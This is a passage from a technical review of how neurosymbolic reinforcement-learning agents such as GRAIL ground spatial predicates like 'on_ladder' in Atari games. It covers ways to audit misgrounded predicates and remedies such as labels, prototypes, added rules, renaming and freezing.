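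| Learned, aligned to GPT-4o's proxies | 3,540 ± 131 | 874 ± 40 | −5,253 ± 95 |
| Claude's proxies, used unchanged | 910 ± 63 | 559 ± 46 | −5,388 ± 60 |
| GPT-4o's proxies, used unchanged | 1,112 ± 40 | 783 ± 63 | −5,171 ± 124 |
| Hand-written | 3,683 ± 29 | 983 ± 93 | not reported |

Alignment to Claude's proxies nearly tripled the return in Kangaroo but made almost no difference in the other two games, with gains of 28 points in Seaquest (about 0.3 standard errors) and 65 in Skiing (about 0.9). Alignment to GPT-4o's proxies did worse than no alignment in both Seaquest and Skiing.

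Three runs also can't show that the conditions are equal. A 95% interval for the Seaquest difference extends about 400 points in each direction. The comparison also favours alignment slightly, because Shindo and colleagues tried four values of c and reported the best, while the unaligned agents had no such setting to tune.

The paper doesn't measure how misgrounded the unaligned predicates were, so its results don't establish that misgrounded predicates achieved full return in Seaquest and Skiing. Rößler's pictures show that the unaligned predicates were mostly well grounded in Seaquest, whereas in Kangaroo they were wrong in all three runs. Return and grounding therefore went together in the two games where both are known. Neither the thesis nor the paper shows the unaligned predicates for Skiing.

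So the same small gap in return could mean that alignment was unnecessary or that the predicates were wrong in ways that didn't lower the return. An auditor can't distinguish these cases from the scores alone, which is why return can't serve as a grounding check.

Claude's unchanged proxies for Kangaroo capture the general idea of "left of" and "right of" but have badly placed boundaries. In the table, they scored 910, while the unaligned predicates, which referred to the wrong ladders, scored 1,280. An auditor who ranked predicates by return would therefore have ranked the unaligned ones higher.

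Even the proxy scores need a version number. Rößler reports a return of 103 for Claude's unchanged proxies in Seaquest, compared with 559 in the paper, so something in the proxies or the set-up must have changed.

### Predicates attached to the wrong ladder

Kangaroo's level has three ladders, on alternating sides. In Rößler's unaligned runs, `on_ladder` came to mean something like "on the ladder two floors above this one", or one floor above on the opposite side. Still, all three agents reached the joey when they started on the upper floor, and one also did so from the middle floor.

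The fault comes from the soft "or" in the rule for climbing, which applies if `on_ladder` is true for any of the three ladders. Suppose the player is on the top ladder, and climbing leads to a reward. Training should then make climbing more likely in that state, and it can do so by raising the value of `on_ladder` for the top, middle or bottom ladder, since the action is the same in each case.

Chance then decides, and the soft "or" amplifies the result. Rößler set its smoothing constant to 0.01. If the three ladders start with truth values of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, the first receives

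1 / (1 + e⁻² + e⁻⁴) ≈ 87%

of the adjustment, although it was ahead by only 0.02.

Training in other states can correct the mistake. If the player is sometimes two floors above a ladder without being on any ladder, and climbing there brings no reward, an agent that acts on the wrong meaning loses reward. But Kangaroo's ladders never move, so the agent may meet too few such states. Seaquest's divers appear in varying numbers and arrangements, and when only one is on the screen, the agent can't confuse it with another. Rößler hypothesizes that this is why the Seaquest predicates came out better. The hypothesis is consistent with the earlier shortcut counts, though two games are weak evidence.

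Alignment reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Shindo and colleagues show examples of `left_of_ladder` and `right_of_ladder` being true for a ladder on a different platform, and of `on_ladder` being biased towards the top platform even when the ladder in question is lower down. They attribute this bias to the large reward for reaching the top. Such faults typically appear when c is too low. In Rößler's runs without fading, values of 0.1 or less left predicates tied to the wrong ladders, and a value of 1.0 made them reproduce the defects of Claude's proxies. Neither document reports how many predicates or positions were wrong.

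An auditor would also want to know which rules ran. The paper prints this one for Kangaroo:

`right_ladder(X) :- left_of_ladder(P,L), same_level_ladder(P,L)`

Rößler's version has no `same_level_ladder`, so the player walks right because of a ladder it can't reach. With that condition, as with `same_floor` in *BlendRL*, an error about a ladder on another floor does no harm, so reward can't correct it. The two documents give identical returns for the aligned Kangaroo agents, so they presumably describe the same runs, in which case one of the listings doesn't match the code.

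### Plotting every value of a predicate

Because a GRAIL predicate has only two inputs, a single heatmap can show everything it does. With one ladder held fixed, the heatmap colours every player position on the screen by the predicate's truth value. For the misgrounded `on_ladder`, the bright patch appears two floors above the ladder instead of on it.

The map has to show one ladder's atom at a time. A map of the climbing rule's combined value would be bright at the top ladder, as it should be, but the brightness would come from the bottom ladder's atom, which is wrongly true there.

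An auditor can test a network this small on every relative position in whole pixels, instead of only inspecting heatmaps. A 160 by 210 screen has 319 × 419 = 133,661 such positions, and an ordinary computer can run the network on all of them in seconds. With a written definition of the predicate in terms of relative position, the auditor can count every disagreement exactly, without labelled states or sampling. The auditor then needs recordings of the agent only to find out how often each position occurs. Shindo and colleagues published heatmaps but no such count. Their Kangaroo heatmaps come from the best-performing run, although they describe the patterns in the other runs as similar.

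The method works only for predicates with few inputs. If ladders had different heights, the predicate would need a third input and the auditor would need a stack of heatmaps. With ten inputs, plotting isn't feasible. A heatmap also can't show that OCAtari has put an object in the wrong place.

A predicate's meaning has to be defined before anyone looks at a plot of where it is true, because almost any shape can be explained afterwards. In Skiing, the learned `left_of_flag` is true mainly when the skier is to the left of a flag and still uphill of it. This makes sense for steering, but someone who takes the name literally would expect the predicate to stay true after the skier has passed the flag. For `close_by_enemy` in Seaquest, Shindo and colleagues describe the learned region as stretched sideways to suit enemies that enter from the left and right. Rößler describes the predicate as covering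 almost the whole screen, so that even distant enemies activate it. Setting a maximum distance in advance would have settled whether the learned region was an adaptation or an error.

Heatmaps also show how high the values are, which matters in a policy that doesn't round them. In the Seaquest agent aligned to Claude's proxies, `left_of_diver` had lower values than `right_of_diver`, so the submarine tends to go left when it is between two divers. With values of 0.6 and 0.9 and rule weights of 1, for example, going left would be e^0.3 ≈ 1.35 times as likely as going right. This preference isn't visible in the rules. Rößler thought the decisiveness it gives the agent might explain why it did about 15% better than one with hand-written functions, but also suspected a coincidence. In the paper's newer figures, the agent no longer has an advantage, scoring 981 against 983 for the one with hand-written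 functions.

### Why distance from the proxy is not error

In Kangaroo, agents reached the joey more often as L_CA rose, so performance improved as the predicates moved away from the proxies. Shindo and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent has to go beyond the language model's version of the predicates to play well. The result also means an auditor can't use the proxy as the standard of correctness.

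If the written definition of `left_of_ladder` allows the player to be up to 17 pixels above or below the ladder's centre, a correct network is true in five rows of the training grid, or 120 points. The printed proxy is true at only 24 of these. A misgrounded network might copy the proxy's narrow band but place it 50 pixels too high, around another floor.

| Network | Points where it disagrees with the proxy | L_CA for this predicate, with outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 |
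|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96 | 0.19 |
| Wrong floor | 48 | 0.10 |

The misgrounded predicate scores higher. Checking where the disagreements occur would be more useful than comparing scores. If they form a margin around the proxy's region, the network has probably adjusted a boundary, but if they form a separate patch on another floor, the predicate may be misgrounded.

Agreement with the proxy is weak evidence because training pushed the network towards it. Shindo and colleagues acknowledge that a fundamentally wrong proxy could mislead early learning. They used the first syntactically valid function that each language model produced, and left tests with corrupted proxies for future work.

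### High scores and few goals

In the second stage, with enemies present and a neural policy taking part, return and success came apart.

| Agent | Kangaroo: return | Kangaroo: joey reached per episode | Seaquest: return | Seaquest: full rescues per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural policy only | 2,589 | 0.65 | 2,216 | 0 |
| *BlendRL*, hand-written predicates | 5,925 | 3.48 | 4,706 | 0 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 4,993 | 0.66 | 334 | 1.05 |
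| GRAIL with Claude | 8,155 | 0.79 | 868 | 0.87 |

The Kangaroo agent with the highest return reached the joey less than a quarter as often as the one with hand-written predicates. In Seaquest, the two agents with the lowest returns were the only ones that completed a rescue. The averages are also unstable. Rößler reports a standard deviation of 4,615 over three runs for the average of 8,155.

Shindo and colleagues credit GRAIL's learned predicates with the rescues in Seaquest. Rößler considers the logic's part in them rather insignificant, because the blending module had learned to ignore the rules. In Seaquest, the three blending rules that favour the logic had weights of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.24. In Kangaroo, the blending rule that hands control to the neural policy when a monkey is close had a weight of 1.00, while the one that hands control to the logic when nothing is around had a weight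 of 0.01.

Like the PPO and DQN agents described earlier, the Kangaroo agents had learned to collect points by punching monkeys. They waited at the far right of the level, where the monkeys climbed down. The predicate `close_by_monkey` therefore became true for monkeys on the floor above, which kept the neural policy in control. `close_by_throwncoconut` kept the shape of its proxy because the monkeys died before they could throw anything, so the reward provided no signal to change it. Its heatmap looks correct only because the agent never had to use the predicate.

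In Rößler's example episodes, the neural policy's share of the decision was above one half most of the time, and in Kangaroo it was still about one half when no monkeys were present. An auditor would therefore learn little about the agent in the full game even from perfect ladder predicates.

### Who gave the predicates their meaning

In *Review of “GRAIL”*, an anonymous reviewer for Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence objects to the claim that GRAIL grounds concepts autonomously. The agent learns where on the screen `left_of` should be true, but people or language models chose the list of predicates, the rules give each one a fixed role, and the alignment loss pulls `left_of` towards a function that somebody has labelled "left". The reviewer would call this calibrating predicates whose identity comes from outside the agent.

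The objection seems right, and the rules may supply more of that identity than the paper suggests. Shindo and colleagues warn that nothing in the learning process prevents "left" and "right" from being swapped, but with these rules, the reward does. `left_of_diver` makes the submarine go right, so swapping the two predicates would move it away from a lone diver and lose reward. The unaligned runs fit this, since Rößler found confusion between ladders rather than a simple left-right swap. Because each direction has its own action, training on reward can establish a predicate's direction but may leave open which object it refers to.

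The reviewer points out that removing the alignment loss doesn't remove the rest of this outside help, and proposes a further experiment that randomly assigns proxies to the wrong predicates or corrupts some of them. For example, `left_of_ladder` could get the proxy for `right_of_ladder` while the rules stay the same. If the network still learns to output true when the agent is left of the ladder, the rules and the reward were enough to determine its direction. If it follows the wrong proxy and the agent walks away from ladders, the meaning came from the language model. The experiment would be best run both with and without fading, because the network has time to recover once a proxy's influence drops to zero.

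A predicate is more likely to match its name when people have constrained its meaning in several ways, so an auditor needn't treat outside help as a fault in itself. But the help makes GRAIL poor evidence that reward alone can ground predicates, and an auditor shouldn't cite it in support of a system that has no proxies.

The reviewer also asked for confidence intervals because there were only three runs. The reviewer praised the ability to draw each predicate as a low-dimensional map, without which the failure cases would have stayed hidden. The reviewer recommended a major revision, but the submissions list of the journal Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence gives the decision as minor revision. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public reply or revised version.

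### What an auditor could sign

The entries below combine the evidence from the paper and the thesis. "Nothing" means that the published results don't support a statement either way.

| Check | Did the researchers run it? | What an auditor could sign |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each predicate to its source | Mostly; the two rule listings for Kangaroo differ | Small networks compute the spatial predicates from positions in the game's memory |
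| Count the wrong meanings that reward allows | No; Rößler explains one case | Reward can leave `on_ladder` attached to the wrong ladder |
| Train without alignment | Yes, in all three games, with heatmaps for two | Alignment raised return in Kangaroo; any effect in the other two is unclear |
| Plot the predicates | Yes, for selected runs | The ladder predicates in the plotted aligned Kangaroo runs have recognisable shapes on the right floor |
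| Compare every relative position with a written definition | No | Nothing about error rates |
| Measure F1 on labelled states | No | Nothing about how often errors occur in play |
| Overwrite predicates and compare the actions with the rules | No | Nothing about whether the software follows the printed rules |
| Round the truth values | No | Nothing about extra information in the soft values |
| Permute or corrupt the proxies | No | Nothing about how much meaning came from the language models |
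| Measure return and goals in the full games | Yes, over three runs | High return did not mean that the agent reached its goal |
| Record how much the rules contribute | Yes, in the thesis, with example episodes | The neural policy dominated, so approval of the predicates would not cover the full agent |

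## Training predicates to keep their intended meaning

When a predicate fails a check, developers can retrain it with more information about its meaning, rebuild the network so that the wrong meaning is impossible, or correct its name. GRAIL's alignment loss, for example, adds such information during training. Other methods remove different wrong meanings and require different amounts of human work.

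### Labelling the predicate's true value

The most direct remedy is to have someone label a sample of states by whether an enemy is near, then add a penalty during training whenever `near_enemy` differs from the label.

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, worked out how many wrong meanings survive this. Suppose M combinations of true values require the same output, and training includes labels for ν of them. The extractor can still report any of the M for each unlabelled combination, so this output contributes a factor of

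M^(M − ν)

to the number of maps that preserve every output. If training also requires a second network to reconstruct the input from the predicates, two combinations can't share a report, and the factor shrinks to (M − ν)!.

For the jumping agent, only the three combinations that contain a danger leave any choice. The counts below include the intended meaning.

| Danger combinations with labels | Maps left, labels only | Maps left, labels and reconstruction |
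|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Larger tasks need many more labels. In one example from the 2023 paper, a network has to read three bits, but its only feedback is whether the number of ones is odd. Of the possible maps from true bits to learned bits, 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 get every answer right. Reconstruction reduces this to 4! × 4! = 576. In the experiment, the network learned wrong bits with and without reconstruction. By the formulas, ruling out every wrong meaning takes labels for all eight combinations of bits, or six with reconstruction. The number of combinations doubles with each new predicate.

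These counts apply to a network that can treat every combination as a separate case. If `near_enemy` is computed from the enemy's position alone, a label from a state without fires also constrains the predicate in states with fires, so fewer labels are needed. Developers can also reduce the number of labels by labeling the states where several bears extractors disagree.

If a simulator is available during training, it can supply the labels with almost no extra work, even if the finished agent will have only a camera.

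### One labelled example per class

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, get by with far fewer labels. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, which places it as a point in a space. The average position of the labelled examples of a class is that class's prototype. If a new image lies at distance d from a prototype, the class gets a weight of exp(−d²), and dividing by the sum of the weights gives a probability. An image at a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for "enemy near" and 3 from the one for "no enemy near" therefore gives `near_enemy` a value of

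exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−3)) ≈ 0.88

The network is trained to classify the labelled examples correctly and to satisfy the rules on all the other images. In an ordinary network, the correction for an unlabelled image depends only on the error in the output, but in a network with prototypes it also depends on which labelled examples the image resembles.

The table gives DeepProbLog's F1 scores on the predicates. The middle column gives the scores for an ordinary network trained first on the labelled examples and then on the task.

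| Task | No labels | Ordinary network, labels first | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of handwritten digits | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Dashcam images (BDD-OIA) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The first two tasks had one labelled image per class, and the ordinary network also got more than 150 altered copies. For the coloured shapes, that network did nearly as well as prototypes, so the labels themselves account for most of the gain there.

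On the dashcam task, Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 images with 21 predicates each, or 2,646 labels in all. Concept collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so the extractor lumped fewer situations together. But the predicates were still mostly wrong, with an F1 of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.15.

Their theory suggests a reason. If the images of each class form a separate cluster, labelling one example per class removes as many shortcuts as labelling every image in which the class occurs. Handwritten digits cluster well, but dashcam frames with pedestrians may not, because a pedestrian may fill a tiny part of the frame and two such frames may have little else in common.

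When a class has no examples, the software has to place that class's prototype at random among the known ones. On the coloured shapes, leaving out the examples for one class lowered F1 from 0.94 to 0.65, and leaving them out for two classes lowered it to 0.42.

The method may also be less stable than the original results suggest. Andolfi and Giunchiglia reported 98% (± 1) digit accuracy for the version trained with semantic loss, a penalty for outputs that break the rules. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues ran that version ten times for *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) and got 85% (± 17), because some runs collapsed into shortcuts. Their own method, which reached 96% (± 6), lists combinations that satisfy the rules, scores each by how well it matches the prototypes, and trains the network towards the best ones. They left BDD-OIA for future work. One labelled example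 doesn't guarantee that a particular run has learned the right meaning, so developers who use prototypes should train several times and check every run.

### Adding rules

When the existing rules treat two predicates alike, an extra rule can keep them from swapping meanings. For the self-driving car, Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once. An extractor that reports pedestrians as `red_light` will break this rule whenever someone steps out at a green light. The remedy needs no labels, but `green_light` must be correct and the training images must include pedestrians at green lights. It also requires a true rule that distinguishes the two predicates, and some tasks have none. Their overview lists no benchmark on which anyone has evaluated this remedy.

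Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, show how an added rule can fail. They removed the labels for the digit 6 and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule without learning anything about 6s by never recognising an upside-down image as a 9. The network trained with semantic loss did this, satisfying the rule every time but recognising none of the 6s.

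Takemura and Inoue's method writes the rules as a matrix in which each network output corresponds to one statement. To calculate "and" for n truth values, it uses

max(0, w₁ + … + wₙ − (n − 1))

so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7. An additional statement stands for "a rule is broken", and training pushes its value to 0. This method recognised 92% of the 6s, and an older system called DeepStochLog recognised 98%. On a second collection of handwritten digits, the figures were only 42% and 57%.

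They also returned to the task with the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, which has two shortcuts. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 eliminates both, because the digit 2 must then be read as 2, which settles 3 and 4. Yet their method's digit accuracy rose only from 41% to 68%. It reached 99.5% after they also added 0 + 3 and 0 + 4. Adding 0 + 2 raised NeurASP's accuracy from 41% to 97% when the program listed every valid pair of digits, but left it at 41% when the program expressed the same rule as arithmetic. DeepProbLog never got above 0.2%.

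Removing every shortcut therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find the correct meaning. Each new rule also came with new training examples, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rules alone. The experiments used only digit images, with no agent and no reward.

### Adding tasks

Several tasks can share the same predicates. Sharing them with the stone-throwing rule cut the jumping agent's maps from 27 to 4, but some second tasks help much more than others.

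If a network reads digits one at a time, sees only the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2), and gets feedback only on each pair's sum, 10 × 6 = 60 readings of the four digits fit. Adding feedback on which digit is larger reduces the 60 readings to 15. Adding feedback on the product instead reduces them to 4. Marconato and colleagues write that the sum and product together leave only the intended reading, but exchanging 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sum nor the product. Feedback on the sum, the product and which digit is larger leaves only one reading.

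Training on multiple tasks requires an answer for each task or, in reinforcement learning, a reward function for each. Developers can count the surviving maps before supplying these.

### Remedies that need neither labels nor new tasks

Reconstruction rules out merged predicates but not swapped ones, as the earlier count showed. It also requires the software to redraw the input, which is hard when the input is a busy street scene.

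Contrastive learning has a similar effect with fewer resources. It trains the network to assign the same predicates to altered copies of an image and different predicates to different images. The alterations must not change which predicates are true. Moving an enemy by a few pixels is harmless for a predicate that recognises enemies, but it can change the correct value of `near_enemy`.

An entropy term rewards the extractor for using all combinations equally often across a batch of images. The merged extractor loses some of this reward because it never reports a fire, while the swapped extractor keeps the full reward. If enemies are rare, the term also pushes the network to report them too often.

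Processing each object separately reduces the jumping agent's maps from 27 to 1, if the detector identifies the objects correctly. This method can't distinguish two properties of the same object, such as whether an enemy is awake and whether it faces left. That may be why Marconato and colleagues list it as failing on the coloured shapes, where each object has both a shape and a colour.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared several remedies on the digit sums. The scores are F1 on the predicates, and "labels" means they labelled every 4 and every 9 in the training set.

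| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy and labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, entropy and labels | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

They conclude that the older remedies match prototypes only when all three are combined, and only for two of the systems. But their figures show that entropy and labels together are enough for those two. Neither is enough alone, although entropy by itself raised the score of Logic Tensor Networks from 0.05 to 0.55. Labels for two digits don't determine the other eight, and entropy spreads the reports over all ten digits without matching them to the right images.

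Marconato and colleagues' overview lists full predicate labels as sufficient on arithmetic and on two synthetic visual tasks, but not on BDD-OIA. Prototypes, entropy and a method that infers likely labels from the rules also fail there. The overview gives no score for full labels on BDD-OIA, so it is unclear how badly they fell short. BDD-OIA's 21 true-or-false predicates have about two million combinations, and nobody can label more than a small fraction of them. For a developer whose agent works from camera images, the 0.16 is more relevant than the 0.96.

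### Learning symbols from thousands of instructions

The best evidence from reinforcement learning comes from agents that follow many instructions with one shared vocabulary. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 10,000 instructions in linear temporal logic, such as reaching the egg, then the pickaxe, then the door, without touching lava. The agents saw images without labels for objects such as the egg. They received a reward of 1 for completing the instruction, −1 for making it impossible to complete, and 0 otherwise.

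A network called the grounder identifies the symbol that holds in each image. Software uses that symbol to remove the completed part of the instruction. A second network then uses the image and the remaining instruction to pick an action, so the policy isn't readable even though the instructions are.

To train the grounder, the software turns each instruction into a reward machine and replays stored episodes through it. If an egg is required to reach the machine's next stage and the grounder gives "egg" a probability of 0.8, the machine moves to that stage with probability 0.8. After the replay, the software compares the predicted rewards with the real ones and adjusts the grounder. It stores only episodes that ended in success or failure, or that it wrongly classified as having done so.

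If the agent is trained only on the instruction "egg, then door", it can confuse the pickaxe with the apple without making wrong predictions. Once it is also trained on an instruction that involves the apple, the same confusion leads to a wrong prediction. Earlier work with neural reward machines needed intermediate rewards to learn the symbols well, but in Pannacci and colleagues' system, the variety of tasks was enough. They did not train the same system on one instruction for comparison, so the evidence that variety made the difference is indirect.

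The experiments used a 7 × 7 grid, with five kinds of item in new places every episode, and a continuous plane with coloured zones. If the grid's layout had been fixed, the grounder could have memorised one image per symbol. In the grid, the grounder converged within a million frames, about 5% of a training run. On the plane, its accuracy passed 95% but did not reach 100%, because it is harder to tell whether the agent is just inside a zone.

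The table shows average returns over five runs, where 1 is perfect. "Longer" means unseen instructions with longer sequences, and "more" means unseen instructions with more sequences at once. The earlier method, from 2020, also uses no prior knowledge of the symbols.

| World and instructions | Learned symbols | True symbols | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, as in training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
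| Grid, longer | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Grid, more | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.842 |
| Grid with an item to avoid, as in training | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| Grid with an item to avoid, longer | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
| Grid with an item to avoid, more | 0.962 | 0.964 | −0.012 |
| Plane, as in training | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| Plane, longer | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.805 |
| Plane, more | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |
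| Plane with a zone to avoid, as in training | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |

Using learned symbols instead of the true ones barely reduced performance, except on the plane with more sequences. The last row is the most interesting for an auditor because every method failed, including the one with the true symbols, yet the grounder was still more than 95% accurate. A low score therefore doesn't prove misgrounding either.

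The set-up is easier than most games because every symbol depends only on where the agent is, and exactly one symbol holds at a time. Predicates such as `near_enemy` and `near_fire` can be true at the same time, so the method would need a separate symbol for each combination, or 1,024 for ten predicates. The method also needs correct instructions and a reward that matches each one.

### What SymDQN and human gaze contribute

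*SymDQN* (Amador and Gierasimczuk, 2025) trained an agent on a 5 × 5 grid where crosses are worth 1 point, circles −1 and squares 0. The agent learns to recognise shapes without labelled examples, but the designers cut the image into 25 cells, fixed the number of classes at five, and supplied the effect of each move. They also wrote three axioms: every shape has a label, no shape has two labels, and different shapes have different labels.

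These axioms discourage merging but don't determine which label means "circle". All 5! = 120 ways of assigning five labels to five classes satisfy them equally. Counting identifies the agent's label, because the agent is the only thing that appears exactly once in every state. Another network learns the reward for each label. These rewards identify crosses and circles but don't distinguish squares from empty cells, because both are worth 0.

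The best version ignores any move whose predicted immediate reward is more than 0.5 below the best available. It earned 71% of the maximum score, compared with 64% for an ordinary network, and stopped collecting circles altogether. This suggests that the labels for circles were good, but Amador and Gierasimczuk do not report accuracy for the shapes.

The system in *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) relies on much more outside knowledge. It is also called GRAIL but is unrelated to the one that learns `left_of_ladder`. It imitates a human player in three Atari games, using hand-written predicates and rules. OCAtari supplies true-or-false labels for training the predicate network, which is then frozen. Another network learns from eye-tracking data to predict where the player would look.

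The predicted gaze rescales a predicate's truth value after the network has computed it. This doesn't help the network learn what the predicate means, and it can undo the grounding. Suppose the frozen network gives `close(player, enemy)` a value of 0.9, and 10% of the predicted gaze falls on each of the two objects. The gaze score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so the rules receive 0.9 × 0.19 ≈ 0.17. The predicate now means something like "close, and a person would be looking". An auditor who tests the frozen network would approve the value of 0.9, although the rules use 0.17.

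With the same rules and predicates, gaze raised the average score from 2,519 to 6,308 in Asterix, from 454 to 502 in Seaquest and from 24.6 to 30.0 in Freeway. Prabhakar and colleagues don't report how accurate the predicates were. The training loss printed in their paper penalises the network only for missing true statements, so a network that called everything true would get the lowest possible loss. The code probably also penalises calling false statements true, but that is worth checking.

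### Renaming a predicate after training

If labelled states show that two predicates have exactly swapped meanings, an engineer can correct the names without retraining anything. In the ambulance with the swapped extractor, `pedestrian` detects red lights and `red_light` detects pedestrians. The engineer can correct these names in two ways, which have different results.

Renaming the predicates in both the extractor and the rules leaves the driving unchanged. The rules now read

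`stop :- red_light`
`stop :- pedestrian, not emergency`

and anyone can see that the ambulance may drive at people. To fix the driving, the engineer has to leave the rules as they were and reconnect the extractor's outputs, so that the output for people feeds `pedestrian`. This is sound because each output tracks exactly one real property. An output that tracks the opposite of a property is just as easy to repair, by adding "not".

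Renaming cannot fix the merged extractor, whose `red_light` predicate also covers people. `reason_to_stop` would be a more accurate name, but the extractor would still have to learn to distinguish red lights from people, as the ambulance requires.

Some faults fall between these cases. Of the six maps that survive reconstruction for the jumping agent, one is correct and one is the swap. In each of the other four, one predicate is true when exactly one danger is near. For example, `near_enemy` may be right while `near_fire` means "an enemy or a fire is near, but not both". No information is lost, but no simple name fits the second predicate. An engineer could recover whether a fire is near with a rule that it is near when exactly one of the two predicates is true.

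Before renaming anything, the auditor needs labelled states from every combination, including the rare ones. If the auditor checks only a few states, each with a single danger, any of these faults can look like a clean swap or a correct extractor.

### Freezing predicates before further training

A predicate that passes every check can still change if training continues. Further training on reward might lower the value of `near_enemy` for sleeping enemies, as in the earlier example, because the agent plays better that way. Freezing the extractor prevents this. Training then adjusts only the rule weights and any neural policy, so every state keeps the truth values it had during the audit.

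This works only if the developers freeze everything that affects the predicate, including the object detector and any layers it shares with other networks. They can test this by running the extractor on a fixed set of states before and after training. The outputs should be identical.

Freezing also preserves mistakes. If the next level has enemies of a new colour, a frozen `near_enemy` can't learn to recognise them. If the agent would do better by jumping at 26 pixels instead of 20, training can't move the predicate's boundary, so the policy needs another predicate. The error rate in use can still change, because a new policy may visit states where the extractor was always wrong.

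None of these papers compares frozen predicates with trainable ones. Pannacci and colleagues compared the two options for the network that encodes the instructions, using the true symbols, and the frozen version did better on both kinds of task. They suspect that the untrained parts of the agent disrupt a good network early in training. The same could happen to predicates. Developers who need the predicates to adapt can keep the labelled examples in the training loss and repeat the checks at intervals.

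### Which remedy to try first

| What the check found | Remedy to try first | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Right meaning, wrong boundary | Move the cut-off, or add labels near the boundary | Soft values still reach the rules unless the software rounds them |
| Clean swap, or true and false reversed | Reconnect the outputs and keep the rules | Rare combinations may not follow the same pattern |
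| Two objects merged, with a reliable detector | Compute each predicate from its own object | Detector errors become predicate errors |
| Two properties merged, with a simulator | Labels for each property alone, both together and neither | Camera images may differ from simulated ones |
| Two properties merged, with few labels | Prototypes, with several training runs | Classes that don't cluster, as on BDD-OIA |
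| Two predicates interchangeable in the task, with no labels | A second task that treats them differently | The new task may leave other shortcuts |
| Errors only in a rare combination | Constructed and labelled states of that combination | Other untested combinations |
| Predicate follows a shadow or a colour | Labelled states in which the two cues disagree | Another cue may take the shadow's place |
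| Soft values carry extra information | Round them, or add the missing predicate | The score may fall |
| Predicate was right before further training | Restore the earlier version and freeze it | It can't adapt to new objects |
| The observation doesn't show the property | Another sensor | More training can't help |
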